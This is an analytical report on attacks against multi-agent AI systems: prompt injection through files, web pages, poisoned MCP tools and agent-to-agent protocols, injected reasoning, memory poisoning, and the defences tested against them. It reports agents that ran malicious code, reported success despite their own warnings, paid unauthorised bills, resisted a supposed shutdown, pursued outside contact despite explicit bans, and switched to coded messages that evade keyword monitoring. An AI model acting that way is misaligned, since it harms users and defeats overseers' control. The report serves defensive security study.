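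In the web version, an agent visits a page with instructions to download the malicious file, and opening it starts the same sequence. Triedman and colleagues tested several versions of the attack on AutoGen with three ways of choosing the next agent: Magentic-One and Selector, which both use an orchestrator, and round robin, in which the agents take turns in a fixed order. The table gives averages over GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

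| What carried the attack | Magentic-One | Selector | Round robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local text file | 58% | 64% | 58% |
| Web page leading to a download | 67% | 70% | 77% |
| Screenshot of that web page | 30% | 27% | 36% |
| Web page containing the code itself | 22% | 22% | 19% |

These averages come from the separate results for each model. The paper's summary appears to switch AutoGen's figures for local files with those for downloads, so its headline range of 45 to 64 percent for malicious web pages is probably too low. CrewAI and MetaGPT, the other two frameworks tested, ran the attacker's code from the web in about half of attempts.

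The carriers therefore included images, but these were unperturbed. The screenshot showed the attacker's text in plain sight, with no machine-readable text behind it. It worked less than half as often as the ordinary page in all three arrangements, though only slightly less than half as often in one of them. Attacks using the screenshot succeeded in 42 to 65 percent of runs with Gemini 1.5 Pro and in at most 8 percent with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

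The researchers also recorded a video of themselves reciting the attack text. The system transcribed the speech and occasionally opened a reverse shell. The researchers call the results inconsistent and give no success rate. The attack was in the audio, so the test provides little evidence about whether a video's images could deliver one.

Safety training in the individual models didn't prevent any of this. When a user asked for a reverse shell directly, GPT-4o refused 72 percent of the time and never opened one. With the download page, it opened one in 58 to 73 percent of runs on AutoGen. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused, so the file reader wrote its own reverse shell with a note not to execute it,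 but the code-running agent executed it.

The false error message used by Triedman and colleagues is a prompt injection by the usual definition, with a disguise suited to an orchestrator. They argue that their attack is different because three older injection texts almost never worked on the same systems, but that result shows that the older texts are weak.

It is also unclear how much the hand-overs contribute. Round robin has no orchestrator to mislead, yet it had the highest rate for the download page, so a shared message history may be enough. The experiments don't include a setup in which one agent can both read files and run code, though such an agent can fall for a similar trick. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes DockerDash, an attack in which instructions hidden in a software package's metadata made Docker's assistant,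 Gordon, run an attacker's commands on a developer's machine.

### Poisoned tools

If agents share a set of tools, an attacker can reach all the agents through them, without sending a message or deceiving any one agent first. *FuncPoison* (2025) tested this on two multi-agent driving systems. Specialised agents perceive the surroundings, reason about them and plan the car's path. These agents share a function library, a collection of small programs for processing sensor data and navigating.

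The attack exploits the written descriptions that agents use to choose functions and the standard format of function calls, which an attacker can imitate. In tests, it made planned paths considerably less accurate, could make several targeted agents misbehave together, and got past a range of defences.

A car with cameras can therefore make a bad decision even when its images are unaltered. But the attacker has to alter the library first, and a manufacturer can protect its own software much better than a web agent can protect itself from pages written by strangers.

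Many office agents load tools from outside, which makes this easier. They usually do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A company that wants agents to use its database, for instance, runs an MCP server, a program that lists and describes the available tools and carries out the agents' calls. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* counts more than 10,000 published servers.

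AI Central's *The Model Context Problem* describes MCPTox, an August 2025 benchmark that tested hidden instructions in tool descriptions using 1,312 malicious cases built on 45 real servers. The attacks succeeded more than 60 percent of the time on several models and 72.8 percent of the time on the most vulnerable, OpenAI's o1-mini. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable because they followed instructions better. Help Net Security notes that some installations fetch the newest version of a server every time an agent loads it, so approving a tool once may not be enough.

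### Protocol pivoting

MCP connects agents to tools, while Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to one another, including agents from different companies. An agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what it can do and how to contact it. Another agent can then send it a task and receive updates until the task is finished. Each agent keeps its memory and internal state private, which protects company data but makes it harder for the recipient of a request to find out what led to it.

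A2A messages can carry structured data and files as well as text, according to *What Is the Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Protocol?* (Totten, 2026). A perturbed photograph could therefore travel between companies as an ordinary attachment.

In October 2026, news outlets reported on attacks that the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin calls protocol pivoting. The attacker gets an instruction into one agent, which passes it on as a normal task. The next agent or server accepts the task because it comes from inside the organisation, and carries it out with access the attacker never had. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) reports that the problem was found over five months at organisations including JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, Weaviate and French government bodies.

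The most serious published flaw was in Google's MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases. According to *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), the toolbox checked the values that users supplied, but its web client followed redirects without checking where they led. An attacker could supply a value that sent a request to an address that redirected it to a private service inside the company's network, which an outsider couldn't contact directly. This is called server-side request forgery.

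The flaw scored 8.0 out of 10 for severity. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, reports that Google fixed it in version 1.5.0 by restricting which network addresses the toolbox can contact. A second flaw, in Rapid7's Bulk Export MCP, scored 2.7 and allowed an attacker to insert data into a database query. Rapid7 has fixed it too.

These scores don't measure the danger of a chain of agents. Both flaws are familiar kinds of web software bug, and NVD notes that an attacker could supply the crafted value directly, without a prompt. The score breakdown in OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) includes serious harm to the toolbox but none to any other system, so the 8.0 doesn't account for the "pivot". It also lists no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw.

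*ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* reports an objection from Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. He seems right about how the attack starts, and Triedman's false error message could be described the same way. The new name is still useful if it directs attention to the server at the end of the chain. Training a model to resist injections would not have repaired the toolbox, while Google's fix works even if a model falls for the instruction.

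Developers and protocol makers disagree about who should provide such protection. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* describes a related dispute from 2026. OX Security found that some software using MCP ran any command placed in a server's configuration, and argued that Anthropic should change its official code. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the configuration change. The July 2026 revision of MCP didn't settle the matter. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri say the revision removes several older risks, such as session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers, but warn that it makes developers responsible for building critical security boundaries.

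### Signatures, filters and narrow rights

Paul and Nandy tested defences of this kind on their six-agent system for financial filings. They tried 14 attack routes with 50 payloads each. Three routes went through the user's input, four through tools and documents, four through messages between agents, and three through the orchestrator, for example by making it assign a task to the wrong agent or keep a compromised task running. They then added four defences:

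- **Signing.** Each message carries a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of the sender's secret key can produce, and a record of the agents that contributed to it. The recipient sets aside anything without a valid signature.
- **Filtering.** Software at each agent's boundary checks the structure and length of every message, and a small classifier looks for wording that gives orders.
- **Narrow tool rights.** A gateway outside the models blocks any tool call that doesn't belong to the agent's role.
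- **Anomaly detection.** A monitor compares messages with a map of who normally contacts whom, and in what order.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Defence | User input | Tools and documents | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing added | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filtering added | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
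| Narrow tool rights added | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection added | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four added | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that all four together cut the overall success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 percent. The top row does average 31.2 percent over the 14 routes, but the bottom row averages 3.2 percent, so one of the published figures is wrong, though the improvement is large either way.

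The defences added 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds. The filter's mistakes could be a bigger problem than the delay. It wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of harmless content. If each of the job's 15 messages independently had that chance of a false alarm, about 30 percent of jobs would have at least one.

### When a genuine agent signs a false message

A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. It would stop the attacker He describes, who can't sign as the victim's colleagues, but it wouldn't stop a deceived agent from passing on an attacker's request, because that agent signs with its own valid key. At the purchasing desk, the web reader would sign its report about the supplier, the orchestrator would sign the assignment, and the mailer would accept both signatures as valid.

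Paul and Nandy nonetheless report that signing nearly eliminated attacks through messages, including those from compromised agents. They argue that injected instructions can't forge a signature, but a compromised agent can sign its own messages, and their results suggest that the test may have missed this case. They credit signing with stopping three of the four message routes. The fourth, in which an agent's long replies push the recipient's instructions out of its context, succeeded 28 percent of the time without signing. If signing had no effect on that route, the average success rate across all four would be at least 7 percent, but they report 2.8 percent. The test messages probably lacked valid signatures, as messages from an intruder in the channel would, so signing blocked them regardless of their content.

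The record of contributors is more useful against deception than the signature itself, provided that the system acts on it. A rule could require a person's approval before the mailer sends contracts in response to any request that began with a web page. Software should enforce the rule, since Lee and Tiwari's sender labels, which left the decision to the model, barely helped on their own. The rule would add approvals for legitimate requests too, since much of the desk's legitimate work also begins with web pages.

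Narrow tool rights don't depend on a model noticing an attack, and in the test they stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. Help Net Security reports that half of the MCP toolsets that can communicate externally also take in untrusted content and have access to sensitive data. Many companies could therefore reduce their risk by separating these abilities. But separation alone doesn't stop a hijacked orchestrator, which can still have the mailer send email or Triedman's code-running agent run code, because their roles allow it. These agents need narrower rights within their roles. The mailer could be limited to a fixed list of addresses, and the code runner to an isolated computer with no private data or network access.

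The test is also weak evidence of how well the defences would stop a determined attacker. Paul and Nandy designed the system, the attacks and the defences themselves, and they used a fixed set of payloads that they did not adapt to the new defences. They acknowledge that attackers who adapt may do better, and cite a review in which such attacks beat leading defences more than 85 percent of the time.

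Their system handled only text. If the web reader forwarded a perturbed photograph, the message's signature would be valid, the classifier would find no wording to flag, and the message could follow its normal route. Only the rules that don't depend on a message's apparent meaning would still apply. A format that allows no images would remove the photograph, and narrow permissions would limit what the next agent could do if it processed the photograph.

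## Attacks on perception, communication and reasoning compared

The studies described so far tested different attacks on different systems, so their success rates can't show which part of a multi-agent system is weakest. To compare the parts directly, researchers at the Chinese retailer JD.com ran ten attacks on one multimodal system in *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*. Their framework, HAM3, sorts attacks into three layers: perception (the images and questions that come in), communication (what the agents exchange) and reasoning (the steps they write on the way to an answer). They conclude that reasoning is the most fragile layer. Two of the ten attacks do stand out in their data, but the attacks need such different access that the results are weak evidence of where a real attacker would start.

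### One system, three reasoning styles

In the test system, an orchestrator divides each question among six specialist agents, which handle image understanding, people's attributes, object detection, image conversion, segmentation (tracing the outline of each object) and coding. Together they have 13 tools, including one that reads text in a picture and one that finds objects matching a description. The agents share one memory and also keep private ones.

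The questions come from GQA, a collection of often multi-step questions about photographs. The researchers sampled 5,984 image-question pairs, on subjects from food to transport. They ran the system on five models: Qwen2.5-VL with 7 and 32 billion parameters (Qwen-7B and Qwen-32B below), GLM-4V-Plus, o1-mini and GPT-4o.

In each run, all the agents followed the same reasoning style. For a question such as "What animal is the woman riding?", the styles work like this:

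- **ReAct** alternates reasoning with action. The agent writes a thought, calls a tool to find the woman, processes the result and writes its next thought. It has no separate step for checking earlier ones.
- **Plan-and-Solve** starts with a complete plan, such as finding the woman, then the animal under her, then naming it. The agent then carries out the plan, so a mistake in it affects everything that follows.
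- **Reflexion** adds a review. After an attempt, the agent writes a critique of its own work and uses it in the next attempt.

### The ten attacks

Attacks on perception change the input before any agent starts work:

- **Image instructions.** The attacker puts instructions into the picture, for example as overlaid text. He needs control of the picture only.
- **Text instructions.** He adds instructions to the question or to other text that the agents receive.
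- **Image and question together.** He rewrites the user's question and alters the picture to match, so he needs control of both.

Attacks on communication change who takes part and what they share:

- **Fake agents.** He adds a false specialist or swaps one for a real specialist, which requires control of the system's configuration.
- **Blocking.** He instructs the orchestrator never to finish and two specialists to keep asking each other for checks, so the task goes round in circles. He needs to edit all three agents' instructions, whereas CORBA stalled groups with a message that spread by itself.
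- **False memories.** He places invented conversations in the agents' shared memory.
- **Shared instructions.** He inserts the same misleading text into several agents' system prompts.

Attacks on reasoning interfere with how an agent works towards its answer:

- **Fake tools.** He adds counterfeit tools to the agents' list or substitutes them for genuine ones.
- **Changed roles.** He edits an agent's system prompt to give it a different role or authority.
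- **Injected reasoning.** He inserts false steps into an agent's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. A false step might claim that a tool is broken, that the request is dangerous or that the evidence contradicts itself. He needs write access to that text while the agent is working.

The layers in HAM3 don't correspond to levels of access. HAM3 classifies changing shared instructions as an attack on communication and changing agents' roles as an attack on reasoning, although both require editing system prompts.

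### How many correct answers were lost

The attack success rate in HAM3 covers only questions that the system normally gets right. If $S$ is the set of those questions and $A$ is the subset that it gets wrong under attack, then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|A|}{|S|}.$$

Suppose the system answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an attack makes 390 of those answers wrong. The attack's success rate is 390/600, or 65 percent. The 400 questions that the system got wrong before the attack don't count toward this rate. If they stay wrong, accuracy over all 1,000 questions falls from 60 to 21 percent.

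The table shows the rates for three combinations of model and reasoning style, and the average over all 15 combinations.

| Attack | Layer | ReAct, Qwen-7B | ReAct, GPT-4o | Plan-and-Solve, Qwen-7B | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image instructions | Perception | 57.7% | 41.8% | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Text instructions | Perception | 55.2% | 38.2% | 53.3% | 43.8% |
| Image and question | Perception | 60.8% | 43.2% | 59.8% | 47.6% |
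| Fake agents | Communication | 60.7% | 41.8% | 53.3% | 45.4% |
| Blocking | Communication | 65.0% | 49.0% | 71.8% | 52.2% |
| False memories | Communication | 55.2% | 42.5% | 62.5% | 47.3% |
| Shared instructions | Communication | 62.2% | 44.7% | 56.2% | 47.4% |
| Fake tools | Reasoning | 76.7% | 64.2% | 69.5% | 60.5% |
| Changed roles | Reasoning | 65.5% | 39.7% | 60.2% | 48.9% |
| Injected reasoning | Reasoning | 78.3% | 65.0% | 69.2% | 61.5% |

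The paper says that reasoning attacks have the highest success rates in all settings, but its own results don't quite support this. Injected reasoning has the highest rate in 10 of the 15 combinations, fake tools in three, and blocking in the other two (Plan-and-Solve with each of the Qwen models). The remaining reasoning attack, changing an agent's role, does about as well as most perception and communication attacks. The results are therefore better evidence that injected reasoning and fake tools are effective than that the reasoning layer as a whole is weak.

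Those two attacks are also hard to rank because they are never more than three percentage points apart. The paper doesn't state its sample size, but every rate in the results is consistent with 600 questions, and with samples of that size a three-point gap could easily be chance.

The paper also overstates blocking's lead over other attacks on communication. It puts blocking, at 71.8 percent, about 28 points above shared instructions and 15 above false memories, but the results show gaps of about 16 and 9 points, respectively.

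Qwen-32B's rate is 5.1 or 5.2 points below Qwen-7B's for every attack and every reasoning style, which would be exactly 31 questions out of 600 in all 30 comparisons. Two models tested separately are unlikely to differ by the same amount 30 times, and the paper doesn't explain the pattern. Without an explanation, it is safer to treat the two models' results as one, including for blocking's lead under Plan-and-Solve.

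### What counts as a success

In one of the paper's examples of an attack on image and question together, the picture shows a woman riding an elephant and the user asks what animal it is. The attacker edits the picture and changes the question to "What color is the horse that the woman is riding?" The system answers that the horse is brown. If the edited picture does show a brown horse, the system has correctly answered the question it received. The user still gets a useless answer, but mostly because the attacker replaced the question, and an attacker who can do that has little need to deceive any model.

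The definition also groups together quite different failures. A blocked system may give no answer, and a false reasoning step about danger may cause a refusal. A user would notice either of those, but might well believe a false description of a picture. The researchers don't report how many failures were of each kind.

The attacks may not have caused all of the lost answers, because model outputs vary and a system that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. The researchers estimate that the system's own hallucinations cause failures on 3.5 to 8.5 percent of questions, depending on the model and reasoning style. They don't report a second run without an attack, which would measure this variation directly. The variation probably doesn't explain rates of 40 percent or more, but it could account for much of the smaller gaps between attacks.

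They repeated six of the attacks on 60 questions about charts, using GPT-4o. Injected reasoning again had the highest rate under every reasoning style, at 50 to 58 percent, with fake tools two to five points behind. This supports ranking those two attacks above the others, although each question accounts for 1.7 points.

### Reasoning styles and shared mistakes

All three styles had similar accuracy without an attack. The table shows how it changed.

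| Reasoning style | No attack | Perception attacked | Communication attacked | Reasoning attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 59.0% | 29.5% | 27.6% | 23.6% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 60.9% | 34.6% | 32.0% | 27.6% |
| Reflexion | 61.4% | 33.2% | 31.4% | 30.6% |

The differences between layers are small compared with the total damage. Under ReAct, attacks on perception alone lower performance by about 30 points, and attacks on reasoning lower it by only about six points more. Under Reflexion, the effects of attacking the three layers differ by less than three points.

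Reflexion was the most resistant overall. Averaged over every model and attack, attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time against Reflexion, 49 percent against Plan-and-Solve and 55 percent against ReAct. The researchers attribute ReAct's weakness to its lack of explicit checking, which is plausible but doesn't hold for every model. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Plan-and-Solve (39 percent) than against Reflexion (41 percent). In Wu's tests on web agents, a reviewer that received the attacker's content made the agents more vulnerable, which is another reason for caution about self-review.

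The researchers also distinguished local errors, made by one agent, from systemic errors, in which several agents gave the same wrong output or wrong outputs that fitted together. Systemic errors made up 58.8 percent of failures from attacks on perception, 58.4 percent for reasoning and 49.8 percent for communication. Nearly all the rest were local.

They interpret the systemic errors as a sign that attacks disrupt collaboration throughout the system, but several agents can make the same mistake without influencing one another. Attacks on perception give the whole system the same altered picture and question, and attacks on reasoning insert the injected reasoning directly into every targeted agent. Attacks on communication, where one would most expect mistakes to spread, produced the smallest share of systemic errors, which also casts doubt on this interpretation. To measure how errors spread,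 an experimenter would have to attack one specialist and count errors among the others.

The only defence tested was ONION, a filter that deletes words which make a text less fluent. It removed none of the attack text in 400 attacked tasks, but it did delete file paths and words that the agents needed to call tools. As with CORBA's messages, the wording of the attack was too ordinary for such a filter to detect.

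### The price of access

Anybody who sells a product online can put instructions in a photograph of it. To inject reasoning as HAM3 does, an attacker has to change text that the agents' software is handling while they work, which normally requires breaking into that software first. An attacker with that much access could probably just replace the final answer. The success rates only measure what happens after an attacker gets access, so they don't reflect how hard that access is to get.

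A simple calculation puts the two together. Let $a$ be the chance that an attacker obtains the access he needs, and $s$ the success rate once he has it. His overall chance is $a \times s$, so injected reasoning is the better choice only if

$$\frac{a_{\text{reasoning}}}{a_{\text{image}}} > \frac{s_{\text{image}}}{s_{\text{reasoning}}}.$$

For GPT-4o under ReAct, the right-hand side is 41.8/65.0, or about 0.64. An attacker would have to gain access to the agents' reasoning at least 64 percent as often as they can show the agents an image, which most outsiders seem far from able to do.

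Attackers could gain access to reasoning more easily in some systems. If agents send each other their reasoning along with their results, one deceived agent can supply false steps to the rest, as Triedman's file reader passed on a false error message. OpenAI's "Fake Chain-of-Thought" injections also suggest that an outsider can sometimes imitate a model's reasoning without being able to edit it, though GPT-5.6 Sol resisted most of them.

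Fake tools are the more practical threat. They worked nearly as well as injected reasoning, and an attacker may be able to get one onto an agent's tool list by publishing it and waiting for someone to install it.

Success rates also depend on how well the researchers used the access they assumed an attacker would have. In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested groups of agents that debate an answer before an orchestrator gives the final one. When they added instructions to the orchestrator's system prompt to ignore the debate and return a chosen wrong answer, the attack succeeded every time. In HAM3, the attacks that edit system prompts to block the system, spread shared instructions or change roles succeeded in only 40 to 49 percent of cases with GPT-4o under ReAct. The gap is probably due more to the attacks' design than to how well the agents protect their prompts.

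HAM3's images may also understate the threat, because they come from an image-editing model and were not optimised against the target's weights. Aichberger and colleagues' optimised patches worked every time in their easiest tests, so an attacker who can optimise images might close much of the gap between attacks on perception and attacks on reasoning.

### What an equal comparison would need

The ranking of ordinary jailbreaks also depends on the number of attempts allowed, so comparing them at a single number can mislead. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) compared 11 black-box attacks, giving each the same number of calls to the target model. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, TAP, which uses a language model to search for a working prompt, succeeded on 60.5 percent of requests within five calls, while Best-of-N, which tries random variations of a prompt, succeeded on 43.5 percent.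 Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0 percent and TAP on 91.5 percent.

*Fair ASR* counts calls to the target separately from calls to the attacker's own model because the two aren't interchangeable. Results could likewise be reported separately by the attacker's type of access, whether that is altering a picture, supplying a tool or editing a prompt. There is no obvious way to weigh these types of access against each other, so a single ranking of all ten attacks may not be worth having.

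*Evo-Attacker* (2026) specifies the attacker's access before measuring anything. The attacker controls one agent's tool channel and can watch calls and change a limited number of results in each run, but can't read messages between agents or the agents' internal states. HAM3 could set similar limits, for instance by allowing each attacker to change one item that reaches one agent.

Even when a paper describes its attacker consistently, its success rates may not be comparable. Paul and Nandy say that their attacker controls content but no agents, yet some of their attacks through messages start from an agent that is already compromised. Their planted documents start outside the system, so the success rates for the two kinds of attack cover different steps.

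### Whether a false step sticks

HAM3's high rates for injected reasoning are surprising given other work on altered reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model can respond when a step in its reasoning is changed. Suppose a model has worked out that five apples plus three makes eight, and an experimenter changes the three to a seven. The model may ignore the change and still answer eight, notice it and go back to the question, or use the seven and answer twelve, which is the only response that helps an attacker.

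In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that nine open models trained to reason at length usually recovered when their reasoning was altered. The researchers took problems that every model could solve, stopped each model at a chosen point in its own correct solution and made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. They then had the model continue from that point eight times. In most conditions, the majority of continuations reached the right answer for nearly all problems. Early changes did more damage, and smaller models recovered less well. Recovery could also require much longer reasoning, with some changes more than tripling its length.

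The two findings are compatible if the effect of a false step depends on its kind. A model can check a sum by redoing it from the numbers in the question. With an injected statement that the image tool is broken, the agent can discover the error only by calling the tool, which the statement gives it a reason not to do. A false warning about danger might lead the agent to end the task before it has anything to check.

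Training may also matter, since GPT-4o and the Qwen2.5-VL models are not built for long reasoning. But o1-mini is built for it, and it still lost 71.5 percent of its correct answers to injected reasoning under ReAct. Inserting plain arithmetic errors into HAM3's agents would help distinguish these explanations.

### Wrong answers, wrong actions and newer models

HAM3 measures wrong answers about pictures. It doesn't test whether an attack can make the agents produce prohibited content or take a harmful action, so its results aren't jailbreak rates. It also has no single-agent comparison, so it's unclear whether the specialists made the attacks more or less effective.

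Liu and colleagues make that comparison in text-only debates among five GPT-4o agents, using the same kind of success rate for wrong answers. They divide the group's rate by the rate for one agent facing the same attack. The group reduced the attack's effect if the ratio is below one and amplified it if the ratio is above one.

The ratio depends on the type of harm. It was 0.74 when the attacker planted false documents to cause wrong answers to factual questions. When the attacker hid instructions in shared office files, 11 of 12 ratios were above one. In one of these tasks, the user had authorised only a change of address, and the planted text pointed to a bill. A single agent opened the bill but didn't pay it. In the group, two of the five agents favoured paying at first, all five did after the debate, and the orchestrator sent the money. HAM3's results on picture questions are therefore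 a poor guide to the risk at the purchasing desk, where the danger is an email with contracts attached.

The age of the models is another limit, since all five in HAM3 date from 2024 or 2025. Nobody appears to have rerun its attacks on newer ones. The nearest evidence comes from *MADBench*, where three of the five debaters colluded on the same wrong answer:

| Model | Correct answers turned wrong | Tasks with an unauthorised read or write |
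|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.3% | 7% |

GPT-5 and Astra scored too closely to rank on a test of 100 questions, but both did far better than GPT-4o. HAM3's rates would probably fall on current models too, but the size of the drop is hard to guess from a text-only debate.

Deceptive images remain a problem in recent tests of single agents. In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) placed misleading but readable elements, such as forged system alerts, in the websites, desktops, phones, documents and videos that agents observe. In control tests on nine models, the attacks still worked when the agents had neutral instructions. Telling the agents to put safety first lowered the success rate, but not to zero. An attacker can show an agent a false alert without access to its prompts or reasoning, so perception is the most useful layer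 to retest in a group of current models.

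## Open populations of agents with long memories

HAM3 and *MADBench* tested fixed teams on short tasks. One operator controlled each team and could have removed a bad member or wiped every memory between questions. When agents belong to different owners, nobody can do that for the whole group. If membership is open, anyone can add an agent. Something one agent saved last week may also affect what another does today.

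Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bad Memory* that memory files, stored preferences and knowledge bases help agents improve but also give prompt injections a new way in. A planted memory is hard for an agent to question. It can take the form of a note the agent wrote to itself, so an agent that obeys it seems to be following its own plan (*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, 2026).

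### Eight towns of ten agents

In September 2026, the American startup Emergence AI released the results of Emergence World 2, a simulation of eight towns with ten agents in each. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, seven towns each ran on a single model. Four models were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash), two were Chinese (Qwen 3.7 Max and DeepSeek v4 Pro) and one was European (Mistral Medium 3.5). The eighth town used a mix of models.

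The agents worked for digital money, voted, built tools and kept memories of earlier events. They could amend their town's constitution if at least 70 percent of the surviving agents agreed. They also had live news and more than 120 tools, including a web browser and a way to run code, according to 24 Канал's *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів*.

Most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21. The Grok town collapsed on day four because all its agents ran out of energy, which the simulation required them to maintain. Altogether, the agents made more than 850,000 model calls and processed almost 50 billion tokens, or nearly 59,000 per call.

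Emergence ran each town only once, so a difference between two towns could be due to chance instead of their models. The results show what can happen, but not how often. Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026) reports that the study has not yet been peer reviewed. Emergence also sells infrastructure for multi-agent systems, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing their problems.

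### Three attacks on the towns

From day four to day seven, the researchers sent the agents malicious instructions in three waves:

1. A message from an unknown sender linked to a malicious page.
2. A similar message appeared to come from another resident of the town.
3. A message contained the instructions in its own text, so an agent didn't have to open a link.

In all seven surviving towns, agents recognised the threat and warned others. Some kept interacting with the content anyway, and in a few cases saved it to long-term memory as useful technical information. 24 Канал reports that one group of ten agents leaked information, transferred money, damaged databases and drew in other agents, and that the simulated central bank burned down.

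An agent may recognise an attack and write a warning in one model call, then choose its next tool in another call, where the context might no longer contain the warning. The coding agents in Triedman's tests behaved similarly when they wrote warnings into malicious code and then reported success.

On day ten, the researchers showed every agent a forged memo from the town's administrator, which said that humans were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. In every town, agents began acting on the memo before anyone had checked it. The Gemini agents passed an act to preserve their legacy within 78 minutes, and over the next five days they approved several constitutional amendments, including one that abolished the central bank. A few DeepSeek agents checked the claim and published a correction after two hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept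 circulating. The Claude agents took two days to publish a correction.

The memo was an unusually strong lure because it carried an administrator's name and threatened the agents' existence. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents also looked for ways to survive deletion when they believed that humans might end the experiment. A false claim about something mundane, such as the price of bread, might have spread less.

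Another attack gave agents access to one another's private memories. Techno-Science, a science news site, reports that none of the eight worlds withstood all three kinds of attack. The Grok town doesn't really belong in that count because it collapsed before it could be tested against them.

Two of the three attacks depended partly on ordinary security failures, while the hidden instructions worked through the models. A platform that verified senders could have rejected the forged memo before any model processed it, and normal access controls would have protected private memories. The researchers ran the platform and could bypass such protections, so the towns don't show how easily an outsider could do the same.

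### An address remembered for 46 hours

About 46 hours after the researchers sent the last malicious message, one agent retrieved the malicious address from memory and tried to open it again. By then, agents had recognised the danger and warned one another. Techno-Science writes that the address "was accessed again", while Inc. Russia describes only an attempt, so it isn't clear whether the page loaded.

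The warnings may even have helped the address persist. An agent that quotes a dangerous address when warning its neighbours puts it into their contexts, and some of them may save it. If a later summary keeps the address but drops the warning, an agent that retrieves the summary has no sign that the address is dangerous.

Someone who checked the town an hour after the attack could have found agents that recognised the threat and left the link alone. A stored payload has no effect until an agent retrieves it, which may not happen until the agent returns to a related task. Suppose an agent returns to a stored address at random, on average once every 46 hours. The chance that a test lasting $T$ hours catches it is

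$$P(T) = 1 - e^{-T/46}.$$

A one-hour test would catch it about 2 percent of the time, and a full day's test about 41 percent. Catching it 95 percent of the time would take a test of almost six days. One event is far too little to estimate the real rate, but the calculation shows why a clean result just after an attack is weak evidence that the attack is over.

An attacker can also choose when an agent retrieves the payload. The attack template in *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), which proposes a defence for shared memory, presents the payload as a lesson from past success or a reusable rule. It includes a cue, such as a type of question or a family of tools, that should trigger retrieval later. A test that never involves the cue may miss the attack, however long it runs.

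Searching the stored memories would be quicker than waiting for an agent to misbehave. This works well for a web address, which must stay exact to be useful. It works less well for an instruction that agents reword, because there is no fixed text to search for. The towns' own language would also make searching harder. 24 Канал reports that humans couldn't understand 55 percent of messages in the Gemini town, 50 percent in the OpenAI town and over 40 percent in the Claude town, while the Qwen and Mistral agents' messages remained readable.

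Much of this language may just be the jargon of a group that works together. The OpenAI agents, for example, used "clean null" for a confirmed absence of a signal. But Gazzetta.gr's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο* describes a more troubling case in the Claude town. After the researchers banned contact with outsiders, the agents stopped using the word "contact" and continued in coded messages that a keyword search would have missed.

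### What a reset leaves behind

While analysing their town's economy, those agents had decided that they needed to reach people outside the simulation. They divided up the work, set up public channels and received replies from four real people. They kept pursuing this goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the system prompt. When the researchers finally closed the route, the agents took a collective vow of silence and sent about 81 percent fewer messages, despite instructions to keep working.

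No attacker planted that goal, but the case matters for security because an operator who discovers a planted goal might also start by changing the system prompt. That would leave in place the memories, shared documents and other agents' messages that support the goal.

Cognizant (2026), an IT services company, wrote a joke scripture with six commandments about ranking well with language models and planted it in a long-running population of agents. Only eight agents read the original, but Cognizant reports that it gave rise to a new religion and became an ethical framework. The company is describing its own demonstration, and the text was harmless. If the account is right, though, deleting the original would have done little good, because most of the believers had never read it.

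### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Moltbook, the social network whose posts the *Mind Viruses* researchers searched, drew wide attention in early 2026. Many agents associated with it run on OpenClaw and can start conversations and carry out plans without a person approving each action.

Some news accounts treated Moltbook as evidence of a machine conspiracy. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) discusses reports that agents had asked for an encrypted channel to talk without humans. The 2017 panic concerned Facebook's negotiation chatbots, which had drifted into a compressed, repetitive form of English.

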